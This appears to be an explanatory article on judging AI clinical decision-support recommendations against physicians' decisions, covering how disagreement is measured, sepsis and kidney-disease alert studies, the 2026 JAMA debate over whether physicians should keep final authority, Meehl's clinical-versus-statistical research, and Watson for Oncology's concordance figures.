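# Judging AI clinical recommendations when they differ from physicians: validation, calibration and accountability

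## What decision-support systems recommend and how disagreement is counted

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a recommendation, an alert or a risk estimate about a particular patient. Such systems go back to the 1970s, according to the review *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. In the traditional design, the software matches the patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and shows the result to the clinician, who then decides. Many current systems run inside the electronic health record, where they propose diagnoses, tests, drugs and referrals, or warn that a patient may be getting worse.

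Physicians often decide differently from what a decision-support system recommends. Someone then has to work out which was right, whose judgment should have prevailed, and who is responsible for the harm if the choice was wrong. That work starts with counting the cases in which system and physician disagreed, and researchers count them in quite different ways.

### From patient data to a recommendation

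The oldest kind of system still in wide use is the rule-based alert, which fires when a patient's record meets conditions its designers set in advance. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for patients with both chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, which fifteen primary care clinics tested from February 2021 to February 2022. The rule requires laboratory values that indicate kidney disease, and a systolic pressure (the upper number) above 140 at the current visit and at least once in the two years before it. If the patient takes neither of two standard classes of blood-pressure drug, the alert proposes 5 mg of lisinopril, or 50 mg of losartan if the record shows an allergy to lisinopril's class. The alert appears when the physician opens the chart and blocks further work until the physician accepts it, defers it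 to the next visit or overrides it with a reason. Accepting it places the order in a basket, and the physician must still sign the order to prescribe the drug.

Trained risk predictors learn from patterns in past patients' records instead of following rules written by hand. One example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health records company Epic Systems built to warn of sepsis, a dangerous organ failure caused by infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. The model combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system in the study had tuned it on its own historical records. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes.

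The hospital has to turn the software's score into a recommendation by choosing a threshold above which the software alerts someone. That choice largely determines how often the system and staff will seem to disagree. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so with those thresholds a patient who scores 25 triggers an alert in Michigan but not at Emory.

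Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and generate text in reply, can use clinicians' free-text notes, which the other two kinds of system mostly cannot. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes this ability to process unstructured medical language as the main break with earlier rule-based systems. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied one such tool, AI Consult, at 15 clinics of the Kenyan provider Penda Health from January to April 2025. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, so the word "physician" describes them only loosely.

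Whenever a clinician fills in an important field and moves on, AI Consult sends the model the record so far, with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In one case that Korom and colleagues illustrate, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need. The wording of the model's instructions sets the threshold for alerts. When early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, Penda changed the instructions and the alerts became more lenient.

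### What counts as a disagreement

A divergence is a case in which the system's recommendation differs from the physician's decision. Concordance is the share of cases in which the two agree, and it does not show that either is right. An override is a divergence in which the physician saw the recommendation and decided to act against it.

These definitions don't specify how similar two decisions must be to count as the same. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict test. The study covered 461 visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic in June and July 2024, where a system from K Health, the company that funded the study, offered diagnoses and treatment plans. The system combined several trained predictors with hand-written rules. A visit counted as concordant only if the system and physician agreed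 on the group of diagnoses, the drug with its type and dose, the laboratory tests, and both urgent and non-urgent referrals. Even a different dose of the same antibiotic made a visit discordant. By this test, 262 visits (56.8%) were concordant. The count excluded another 133 visits because the system had withheld its recommendations as too uncertain.

A strict test of agreement can count the system and the physician as disagreeing even when neither is wrong. After weighting, reviewers gave both the same quality score in about 313 of the 461 visits. Only 262 visits were concordant, so the scores must have been equal in at least about 51 of the 199 divergent visits.

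The choice of test can change the result much more than that. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a later trial of AI Consult between April and July 2025 and had experts review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Concordance is therefore 77% if partial adherence counts as agreement and 20% if it counts as disagreement. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a smaller gap in 102,059 virtual primary care encounters. Clinicians chose a diagnosis on the system's list in 84.2% of them, but its top-ranked diagnosis in only 60.9%.

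In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort physicians' responses to recommendations into accept, modify and reject, and record what the physician did instead. This preserves more information than the usual yes-or-no record. Their scheme comes from a company, Altitude, and they have not yet published a validation of it.

### Rejected, never seen, or too late

A physician's recorded decision can differ from the system's advice because the physician rejected the advice, never saw it, or decided before it appeared. Only rejection expresses a judgment about the advice, but studies often count all three together.

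Overrides of alerts that require a response come closest to isolating real rejections. In the kidney-disease trial, physicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and had to give a reason each time. In some overrides the physician agreed with the alert, typing comments such as "already discussed" and "done". In others the physician meant to measure the blood pressure again before prescribing, which is a postponement more than a refusal. One physician wrote "Never met him yet" about a patient whose chart had just opened. Acceptances are also an imperfect measure of agreement. Physicians signed only about a third of the orders they placed from within the alert, and Samal and colleagues found four prescriptions that physicians seem to have signed by mistake.

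Clinicians sometimes override an alert because the alert is faulty, not because they disagree with its advice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a prompt to verify a newly admitted patient's home medications that fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. The clinician who dismissed it was not expressing a medical disagreement. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception, bad timing or a justified decision, so it does not necessarily indicate inattention or unsafe care. Singh and colleagues add that a clinician may accept that the advice is correct but lack the skill or confidence to carry it out.

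Unread advice is harder to detect. At the virtual clinic, physicians had to scroll down to reach the system's recommendations, and Zeltzer and colleagues could not tell who had done so. They therefore could not show that physicians in the 199 divergent visits had overridden the advice rather than missed it. The managers at Penda had more data but faced the same problem. They tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better on this measure than colleagues for whom the software logged alerts without displaying them. Korom and colleagues note that a high figure could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and chose not to act. The compulsory click does not settle which, since people can acknowledge a window without reading it.

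The same hidden logging shows how often physicians' orders match recommendations they have not seen. In the comparison group of the kidney-disease trial, where the alert fired silently, 34.6% of patients received an order in line with the recommendation, compared with 49.9% where physicians saw the alert. So roughly seven in ten of the agreements in the alerted group would probably have happened without the alert.

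A physician and an AI assistant can also make the same mistake by coincidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with 13 Spanish family physicians and 260 simulated consultations. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched the error in 55.8% of cases with the suggestion on the screen and 38.8% with it hidden (both adjusted for physician and case). The difference could be due to chance. Without the hidden group for comparison, a reader might have attributed the whole 55.8% to the assistant's influence.

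Advice can also come too late. Penda first considered running AI Consult when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy, but found in testing that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Some clinicians wrote up their notes afterwards, so the patient might already be collecting the medicine when the alert appeared. Sepsis warnings are prone to the same problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers the older version 1 of Epic's model in two county emergency departments during 2023 and reports a median lead time of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis, which means that about half the warnings came at onset or later. A physician who started treatment an hour before the warning has neither followed it nor overridden it. Wong and colleagues checked for this in version 2 by ending their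 measurement at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In the cases the model caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the hospital system.

The cleanest way to count disagreement is to record the physician's opinion both before and after the system gives its advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of a deep-learning system that classifies images of the ear, did this for each clinician's diagnosis. The initial diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians switched to the system's answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104. A study that recorded only final diagnoses would have missed the 395 disagreements that ended in a switch. This design is somewhat unrealistic, since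 few clinicians at work write down a diagnosis before they see the system's advice.

### A thousand invented cases

Suppose a system and a group of physicians judge the same 1,000 cases, the physicians decide without seeing the system's advice, and the correct answers are known. The system and the physicians agree in 800 cases and are both correct in 720 of them. In the other 200, the system is right in 110, the physician in 60 and neither in 30. The last column shows how a perfect arbiter, who picks the correct answer whenever either party has it, would score.

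| | Cases | System right | Physician right | Arbiter right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, both correct | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Agree, both wrong | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differ, system correct | 110 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Differ, physician correct | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Differ, neither correct | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 780 | 890 |

The system is correct in 83% of the 1,000 cases, the physicians in 78% and the arbiter in 89%. All three are correct in the same 720 of the 800 agreed cases, so the gap of five percentage points between the system and the physicians comes entirely from the cases where they disagree. The system gets 110 of those right and the physicians get 60, a difference of 50 cases in 1,000.

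Concordance is 80%, but that figure does not show which party is right more often. If the 110 and the 60 were swapped, the physicians would lead by five points and concordance would still be 80%. Concordance only limits how large the lead can be. If the two differ in 200 cases out of 1,000, neither can be more than 20 points ahead of the other. Concordance also does not reveal the 80 cases in which both are wrong, and no comparison between the two parties can identify them.

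Divergence is worth taking seriously because the arbiter reaches 89%, whereas always following the system yields 83%. The six-point difference comes from the 60 cases in which the physician is right and the system is wrong. To gain those points, the arbiter must identify these 60 among the 200 divergent cases without overruling the system in the 110 where it is right. Tossing a coin in each divergent case would get 85 of them right on average, for a total of 80.5%, which is worse than always following the system. An arbiter is worth having only if his or her choices in the divergent cases are right more often than the system's recommendations.

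### False alarms and missed cases

In the thousand cases, all errors count the same, but in medicine different errors matter differently. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a dangerous infection. A system flags 20 patients, 6 of whom have the infection. The other 14 flagged patients don't have it and are false positives. The 4 infected patients the system missed are false negatives.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients have an infection, and a system flags 20 patients, 6 of whom are infected. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 6 of 10, or 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 6 of 20, or 30%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the illness is. If only 5 of the 100 patients had the infection and the system flagged the same shares of ill and healthy patients, it would flag 3 ill patients and about 15 healthy ones, and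 its positive predictive value would drop to about 17%.

In the example with 20 flags, a physician who disagreed with every one would be right 14 times and wrong 6 times, and those 6 might be the cases that matter. Real sepsis warnings are similar. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 of the Epic model had positive predictive values between 13% and 26% at the thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity, counting each hospital encounter once.

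The results here also depend on the counting method. With version 1 in the two emergency departments, 7,183 encounters had an alert, and 2,253 of those involved sepsis. Another 3,180 encounters involved sepsis but had no alert. These counts give a positive predictive value of 31% and a sensitivity of 41%. With a six-hour window for sepsis, the positive predictive value in the same study was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%.

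Discrimination is how well the scores behind a system's alerts rank patients who have a condition above those who do not. Researchers usually report it as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. For version 2 of the Epic model, that chance was between 82% and 92%. A system can rank patients that well and still raise mostly false alarms, because far more patients lack the condition than have it. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% have the condition.

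These figures all depend on knowing which patients were ill. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if the record showed both failing organs and a suspected infection, which meant that clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If no clinician suspected a patient's infection, the study could not count the system's alert for that patient as correct. The invented example avoided this problem by stating which patients were ill. Without that information, we would need some other basis for judging whether the system or the physician was right in those 200 cases.

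## Three views on whose judgment should prevail

Patients in those 200 cases need a decision that day, before researchers can work out whether the physician or the AI was right, so someone must make the final call. In August and September 2026, American physicians argued over who that should be, after four authors claimed in the medical journal *JAMA* that letting a physician overrule a good system may make care worse.

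The main medical societies hold that the physician should decide. The *JAMA* article proposes letting a system decide at any task where it has proved better than physicians. Others would assign each kind of case to whichever decision-maker gets better results for patients, with neither having the last word by default.

### The physician decides

The American Medical Association (AMA) restated its position within days of the *JAMA* article, in a framework written with the Digital Medicine Society. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA expects technology to change individual tasks, while "the physician's enduring responsibilities remain remarkably stable". These include human connection, clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that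 anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose 163,000 members are mostly specialists in internal medicine, took the same side. Its position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), holds that AI tools should "complement and not supplant" physicians' decision-making. The ACP wants the physician's training and observations to remain central to care, even though it grants that some tools "may even outperform clinicians".

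One of its reasons is that a system's recommendation may be wrong if the data it receives are incomplete or wrong, however good the software. For example, if a record lists a drug that the patient stopped taking weeks ago, a system that reads only the record will treat the drug as current, but a physician who asks the patient will find out.

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks asking patients questions is a large part of a physician's skill. Patients usually don't know which details of their illness matter, so a physician has to draw them out. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) prints a reply by two of the *JAMA* authors, and the dispute is partly about a 2026 Oxford study that Wachter had cited. In that study, language models diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case to them than when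 the models received a written clinical summary.

Physicians also weigh what the patient wants. The AMA framework, as quoted by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect "each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". For example, a patient with an irregular heartbeat might fear a serious bleed more than a stroke. Even if a system correctly calculated that a blood thinner would prevent more strokes than it would cause bleeds, the patient could reasonably refuse it. Daneshvar and colleagues also worry that a developer's interests could shape the advice unnoticed, for instance if a system left out a suitable treatment because of its cost.

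In a second position paper, in August 2026, the ACP argued that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance (the working trust between a patient and the person treating them), according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). A patient can ask a physician to explain a decision and can complain about it to a licensing board, but software has no licence that a board could take away.

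Wachter makes a related point with what he calls the doorman fallacy, which TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* summarises. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Physicians likewise do more than diagnose and prescribe. For instance, they tell people they are dying and help them choose what to do.

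In a survey by the physician network Sermo, 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight, as EMARKETER reports in *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The survey is poor evidence about what is best for patients, because physicians' work and income are at stake. The same interests apply to the AMA and ACP, which represent physicians.

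The ACP's own evidence also raises a difficulty for its position. Daneshvar and colleagues note that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, that experts do so as readily as beginners, and that training hardly helps. A physician with the final say may then simply approve whatever the system recommends, mistakes included. To protect independent judgment, the ACP says physicians should know where software has supplied a default, be free to replace it and keep up their own skills. It also accepts that too much scepticism would deprive patients of some of the benefit. But its principle applies no matter how accurate the system is, and the *JAMA* authors reject that.

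### The better performer decides

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, wrote it with Neal and Vinod Khosla, who have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla argued for experiments "that put AI in control" and disclosed his stake in a start-up his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants.

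The four authors reviewed studies published since January 2024 that compared physicians with AI. They concluded that language models now match or beat physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Epocrates quotes them as saying it is "unsettling but seems probable" that AI alone may soon give better care at these tasks than physicians with or without AI.

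Some of the gaps they cite are very large. In a 2025 study, Google's research system AMIE took histories from patient actors in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians judging the conversations rated its questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who worked on 302 of them. In 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, and at lower cost.

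These comparisons don't show how physicians would perform in practice. Microsoft's physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Whyte objects that many of the studies used simulations, some were not blinded and not all support the authors' thesis. According to TecnoAndroid, Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four years. The authors list the shortage of studies in real clinics as a caveat.

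Their most contentious claim is that once AI alone is better than humans alone, "human-AI hybrids actually degrade performance compared with AI alone", so having a physician check the system's work makes the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI experiments in support and offer two explanations. People often distrust an algorithm even after being told it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Physicians who lean on AI may also lose the skill they need to correct it, as seems to have happened to some endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

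Emanuel gave Southwick an example in which the system is right 99.9% of the time, or in 999 of 1,000 cases. Suppose a physician overrides five of those 1,000 recommendations, including the mistaken one. If each case has one right answer, the physician corrects one error and introduces four, so the physician and system together are right in 996 cases instead of 999. A single mistaken override would cancel the gain from catching the system's only error.

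The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong. The physician corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct recommendations. Review then helps only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

In the thousand invented cases, the system was wrong in 170, and physicians had the right answer in 60 of those. Overruling the system would therefore improve the results only if physicians rejected fewer than 60 of its 830 correct recommendations, or about 7%. If they insisted on their own answer in every divergent case, they would overrule 110 correct recommendations, or 13%, and make the results worse. Holding back in half of those 110 cases would make the results slightly better than the system's alone.

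So even if the system is better on average, a physician's review won't necessarily do harm. The effect also depends on how well the physician chooses which recommendations to override. The argument that review does harm is strongest when the system hardly ever errs, because the physician then has almost nothing to correct and many correct recommendations to override by mistake. The systems cited as evidence for that argument err far more often. For example, o3 put the right diagnosis first in only 60% of cases.

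Wachter accepts part of the argument, agreeing that AI will often outperform physicians "given a curated set of facts" and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI does not need anyone to curate the facts. They think the Oxford study tested the wrong thing, because its lay participants were describing a case somebody else had written. A participant might read that the patient had the worst headache of their life and tell the model about a "bad headache". A real patient would be less likely to do this. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to some extent to AMIE, since its patients were actors.

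Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on the virtual urgent-care study by Zeltzer and colleagues, in which K Health's system questioned real patients before the physician saw them. They point out that the physicians' decisions were worse than the system's recommendations, even though the physicians had access to them. The study suggests that a system can collect information from patients itself, at least for simple complaints. It is much weaker evidence that physicians turn good advice into worse decisions, because Zeltzer and colleagues could not tell which physicians had scrolled down to read the recommendations. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the complaints were mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the physicians who judged the answers were not blinded.

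Emanuel and Baker-Butler also think the medical societies overlook how much harm physicians do now. They cite estimates that US doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs that specialists consider unsuitable for their age. They argue that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a less accurate physician in charge would lead to deaths. They compare it to letting people keep driving cars with automatic safety features, which by their figures kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

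The oncologist Vinay Prasad doubts the evidence but calls the thesis "absolutely possible" and is surprised that anyone would disagree.

### Meehl's formula and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made much the same case in 1954, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs information about a person in his or her head, with statistical prediction, in which a clerk can combine the information using a formula or table. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Nearly all the forecasts concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces long extracts from the book.

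One of these studies is directly relevant to the claim that physicians know things the system doesn't. A clerk predicted the first grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota from their school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had the same two numbers plus several further tests, an eight-page form and an interview, but they predicted no better than the clerk, so knowing more about a person evidently does not guarantee a better forecast.

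Another study anticipated the *JAMA* paper's argument about hybrids. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. When they knew a formula's prediction and could adjust it, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the result was only borderline statistically significant. In hybrids' favour, the worst counsellors predicted as well as the best once they could use the formula.

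Later research mostly supported Meehl. In a 1996 preface, he reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies in many fields had found the clinician more accurate. The rest included ties as well as studies that favored the formula. The formula's usual advantage also seems moderate. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that, in the strictest sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

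Critics had long objected that a formula describes groups, while a clinician treats one person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because that delinquent may differ from the rest in ways that matter. The AMA makes a similar argument when it appeals to each patient's unique circumstances. Allport was right that people differ, but someone who sets the 80% aside needs to know how this person differs and whether the difference changes the forecast.

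Meehl described a situation in which a clinician does know this. Suppose an equation predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he broke his leg this morning. You would be right to ignore the equation, because broken legs are too rare to have affected the data behind it, and you don't need statistics to know that a broken leg will probably keep him at home.

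In a medical equivalent, a system recommends lisinopril for a patient's high blood pressure, and she tells her physician that she is pregnant, which her record does not show. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so the physician should override the recommendation, however accurate the system is in general. A physician who rejects the same advice because a patient "seems healthy" has only a general impression, and Meehl's studies give little reason to trust that over a formula.

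The broken-leg exception gives physicians a good reason to keep the power to override, but only if they use it sparingly. Meehl's counsellors who adjusted the formula seem to have seen exceptions where there were none. The exception may also cover fewer cases as systems improve. A formula with two inputs can't take account of a pregnancy, but a language model can once someone has mentioned it in the notes or in a chat. Physicians will keep an advantage when they know a decisive fact that the system lacks, for example because the patient would only tell a person or because it shows in the way the patient walks.

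This is also why chess is an imperfect guide. According to the *JAMA* paper, computers playing alone had by 2017 overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess program has the whole board as input, so its human partner has no private information to add, such as knowledge of a broken leg.

### Evidence on patients decides, case by case

Meehl thought it premature to claim that formulas should always win, and he asked for research "to establish the classes of situations in which each method is more efficient". The third view would likewise divide cases by whether the physician or the AI does better on them, but it adds that doing better must mean better results for patients.

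The physician Sumant Ranji makes the second point in a reply to the *JAMA* article. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on the work of Avedis Donabedian, who sorted measures of health care quality into structure (staff and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to the patient). For example, the number of people with diabetes who have their eyes examined is a process measure, and the number who go blind is an outcome measure.

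Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by tracking processes, and Ranji thinks the results should make people cautious. Some processes lead to better outcomes, but hospitals widely adopted others despite weak evidence that they help. The usual measures also miss things patients care about, such as trust and unintended harm. He sees the same risk with AI, since "what is easy to measure is not always what matters".

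Most of the evidence in the *JAMA* article is of this kind. AMIE asked better questions, and o3 named the right disease more often, but neither study shows that a patient lived longer or suffered less. A 2023 randomised trial comes closest. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. This matters to patients, but it is not the same as having fewer complications. Even the comparison with Waymo weakens the article's case here, because it concerns deaths, and the article has no such figures for autonomous AI in medicine.

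Ranji's main example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult by Agweyu and colleagues. The tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not reduce treatment failure, the trial's main outcome. Emanuel could cite in reply that the clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed. The trial therefore shows that advising clinicians did not measurably help these patients. Only a trial that let a system act on its own could show what it would achieve without clinicians.

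Researchers who have found that AI outperforms physicians can be just as cautious. A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested OpenAI's 2024 o1 models against hundreds of physicians and published the results in *Science* in 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*, o1 beat two experienced attending physicians at diagnosing real emergency-department patients from their records. The team still called for trials in clinical practice. Peter Brodeur, one of its leaders, pointed out that a model can get the diagnosis right but also propose needless tests that could harm the patient.

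The case for dividing the work between AI and physicians rests on signs that neither is better at every task. The *JAMA* article acknowledges a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes and at recognising diseases with unusual features. Aegisdottir and colleagues found that the accuracy of both clinical judgment and statistical methods varied with the type of prediction and the setting.

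One of Meehl's examples shows why dividing cases is difficult. It compared a simple count of risk factors with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists in a sample of 1,000 men released on parole. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would succeed, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. A parole board could not simply trust the psychiatrists about success and the count about failure, because it would have to accept contradictory forecasts whenever a psychiatrist predicted success and the count predicted failure. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, which probably made them look more accurate than they were.

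A workable division of cases therefore has to use something known before the physician or the system gives an answer, such as the patient's age, the type of complaint or how much of the history is missing. Researchers would then have to compare how patients in each group fare under each decision-maker, without letting either skip the hard cases. One way to build such a division into the software is a deferral rule, which withholds the system's advice when the system is uncertain.

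Physicians nearly always make the decision at present, so until that evidence exists, this view leads to much the same practice as the first. Emanuel complains that the wait could be long because the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules discourages the trials that would supply the evidence. Ranji asks for comparisons in real clinics before AI replaces anyone. Whether waiting is safer depends on how much harm physicians' errors do in the meantime, and Emanuel concedes that nobody knows exactly how often physicians misdiagnose.

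### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact. The table lists the main ones and the kind of evidence that would answer each.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| When physicians override a system, are they right more often than the recommendation they reject? | A sample of overrides, judged by reviewers who don't know which answer was the physician's |
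| How often does the physician have a decisive fact that the system lacks? | Physicians' stated reasons for overriding, checked against what the system had received |
| Can a system take a reliable history from real patients? | The same patients questioned by both, with the facts each one missed |
| Does a physician's review improve on the system alone? | Similar cases assigned at random to the system alone or to the system with a physician who can overrule it |
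| Can anyone tell in advance who will do better on a case? | A rule fixed beforehand and tested on new patients |
| Do patients fare better? | Randomised trials that count deaths, complications, failed treatments and patients' own reports |
| Do physicians lose skill by relying on systems? | Physicians' unaided performance over several years, with and without regular use |

Whether the physician or the AI is the better judge could depend on the condition (a sore throat or sepsis, for example), the version of the model, and the clinic.

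Skill is an unusual point of agreement between the ACP and the *JAMA* article, which both warn that physicians may lose it by relying on AI. The ACP concludes that physicians should protect their own judgment, whereas the *JAMA* article concludes that they will become worse at supervising AI. If the loss is real, researchers would still have to find out whether practice can prevent it.

No trial can settle whether patients are entitled to a human decision-maker. Even if an AI system acting alone gave better results in every kind of case and took full account of each patient's stated wishes, someone could still hold that a person whose life is at stake is entitled to have another person make the decision, explain it to them and answer for it. The ACP's claim that AI cannot be accountable to patients is partly a moral claim of this kind, and greater accuracy would not refute it.

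Meehl dismissed such objections in 1986, writing that using a less accurate and more expensive method on someone is not sound ethical practice, and that feeling "warmer, and cuddlier" about it is "a shabby excuse indeed". But he was writing about the comfort of the person who makes the prediction. A patient who wants a human being to decide has a different claim, because the patient will bear the consequences of a worse decision.

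Surveys can show how many patients feel this way, but they can't settle what each patient is entitled to. Daneshvar and colleagues cite one from December 2019 in which 95.7% of 926 respondents thought it important to be told when an AI program had played a big part in their care. They also cite focus groups from the same year whose members wanted the right to opt out. Those answers predate language models, and they might change if people learned that the system was more accurate.

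A right to refuse the system is also narrower than a rule that a physician must always decide. It would protect patients who want a human to decide while letting others choose the system, which the medical societies' position does not allow. Unconscious patients and small children could not exercise this right themselves, so whoever chooses for them would have to judge whether a human decision is worth a lower chance of recovery.

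## Deciding who was right: agreement, expert panels and guidelines

To find out whether physicians are right more often than the recommendations they reject, researchers need a way to tell which answer was correct, called a reference standard. It can be an expert panel, a guideline, a later test or the patient's outcome. The easiest standard to obtain is what other physicians decided in the same cases, and IBM used it for years to promote a system for treating cancer.

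### Agreement with physicians

IBM trained Watson for Oncology with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and by July 2018 some 230 hospitals were using it. For each patient it sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's 2016 advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the tumour board, a committee of cancer specialists, at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. It reported 93% concordance.

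Agreement at the first comparison was only 73%. The board had made some of its decisions two years before Watson assessed the same patients, and new drugs and guidelines had appeared since. The researchers therefore sent the disagreements back to the board for a blinded second review, after which agreement was 93%.

The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, pointed out that this procedure could only raise the figure. Going by the rounded percentages, about 172 cases went back to the board and about 127 became agreements. The board never reconsidered the other 466. If it had moved away from Watson's advice in one in ten of those, concordance would have been about 86%. Boards also sometimes choose differently on a second look for no particular reason. When only the disagreements are reviewed again, that inconsistency can only raise concordance.

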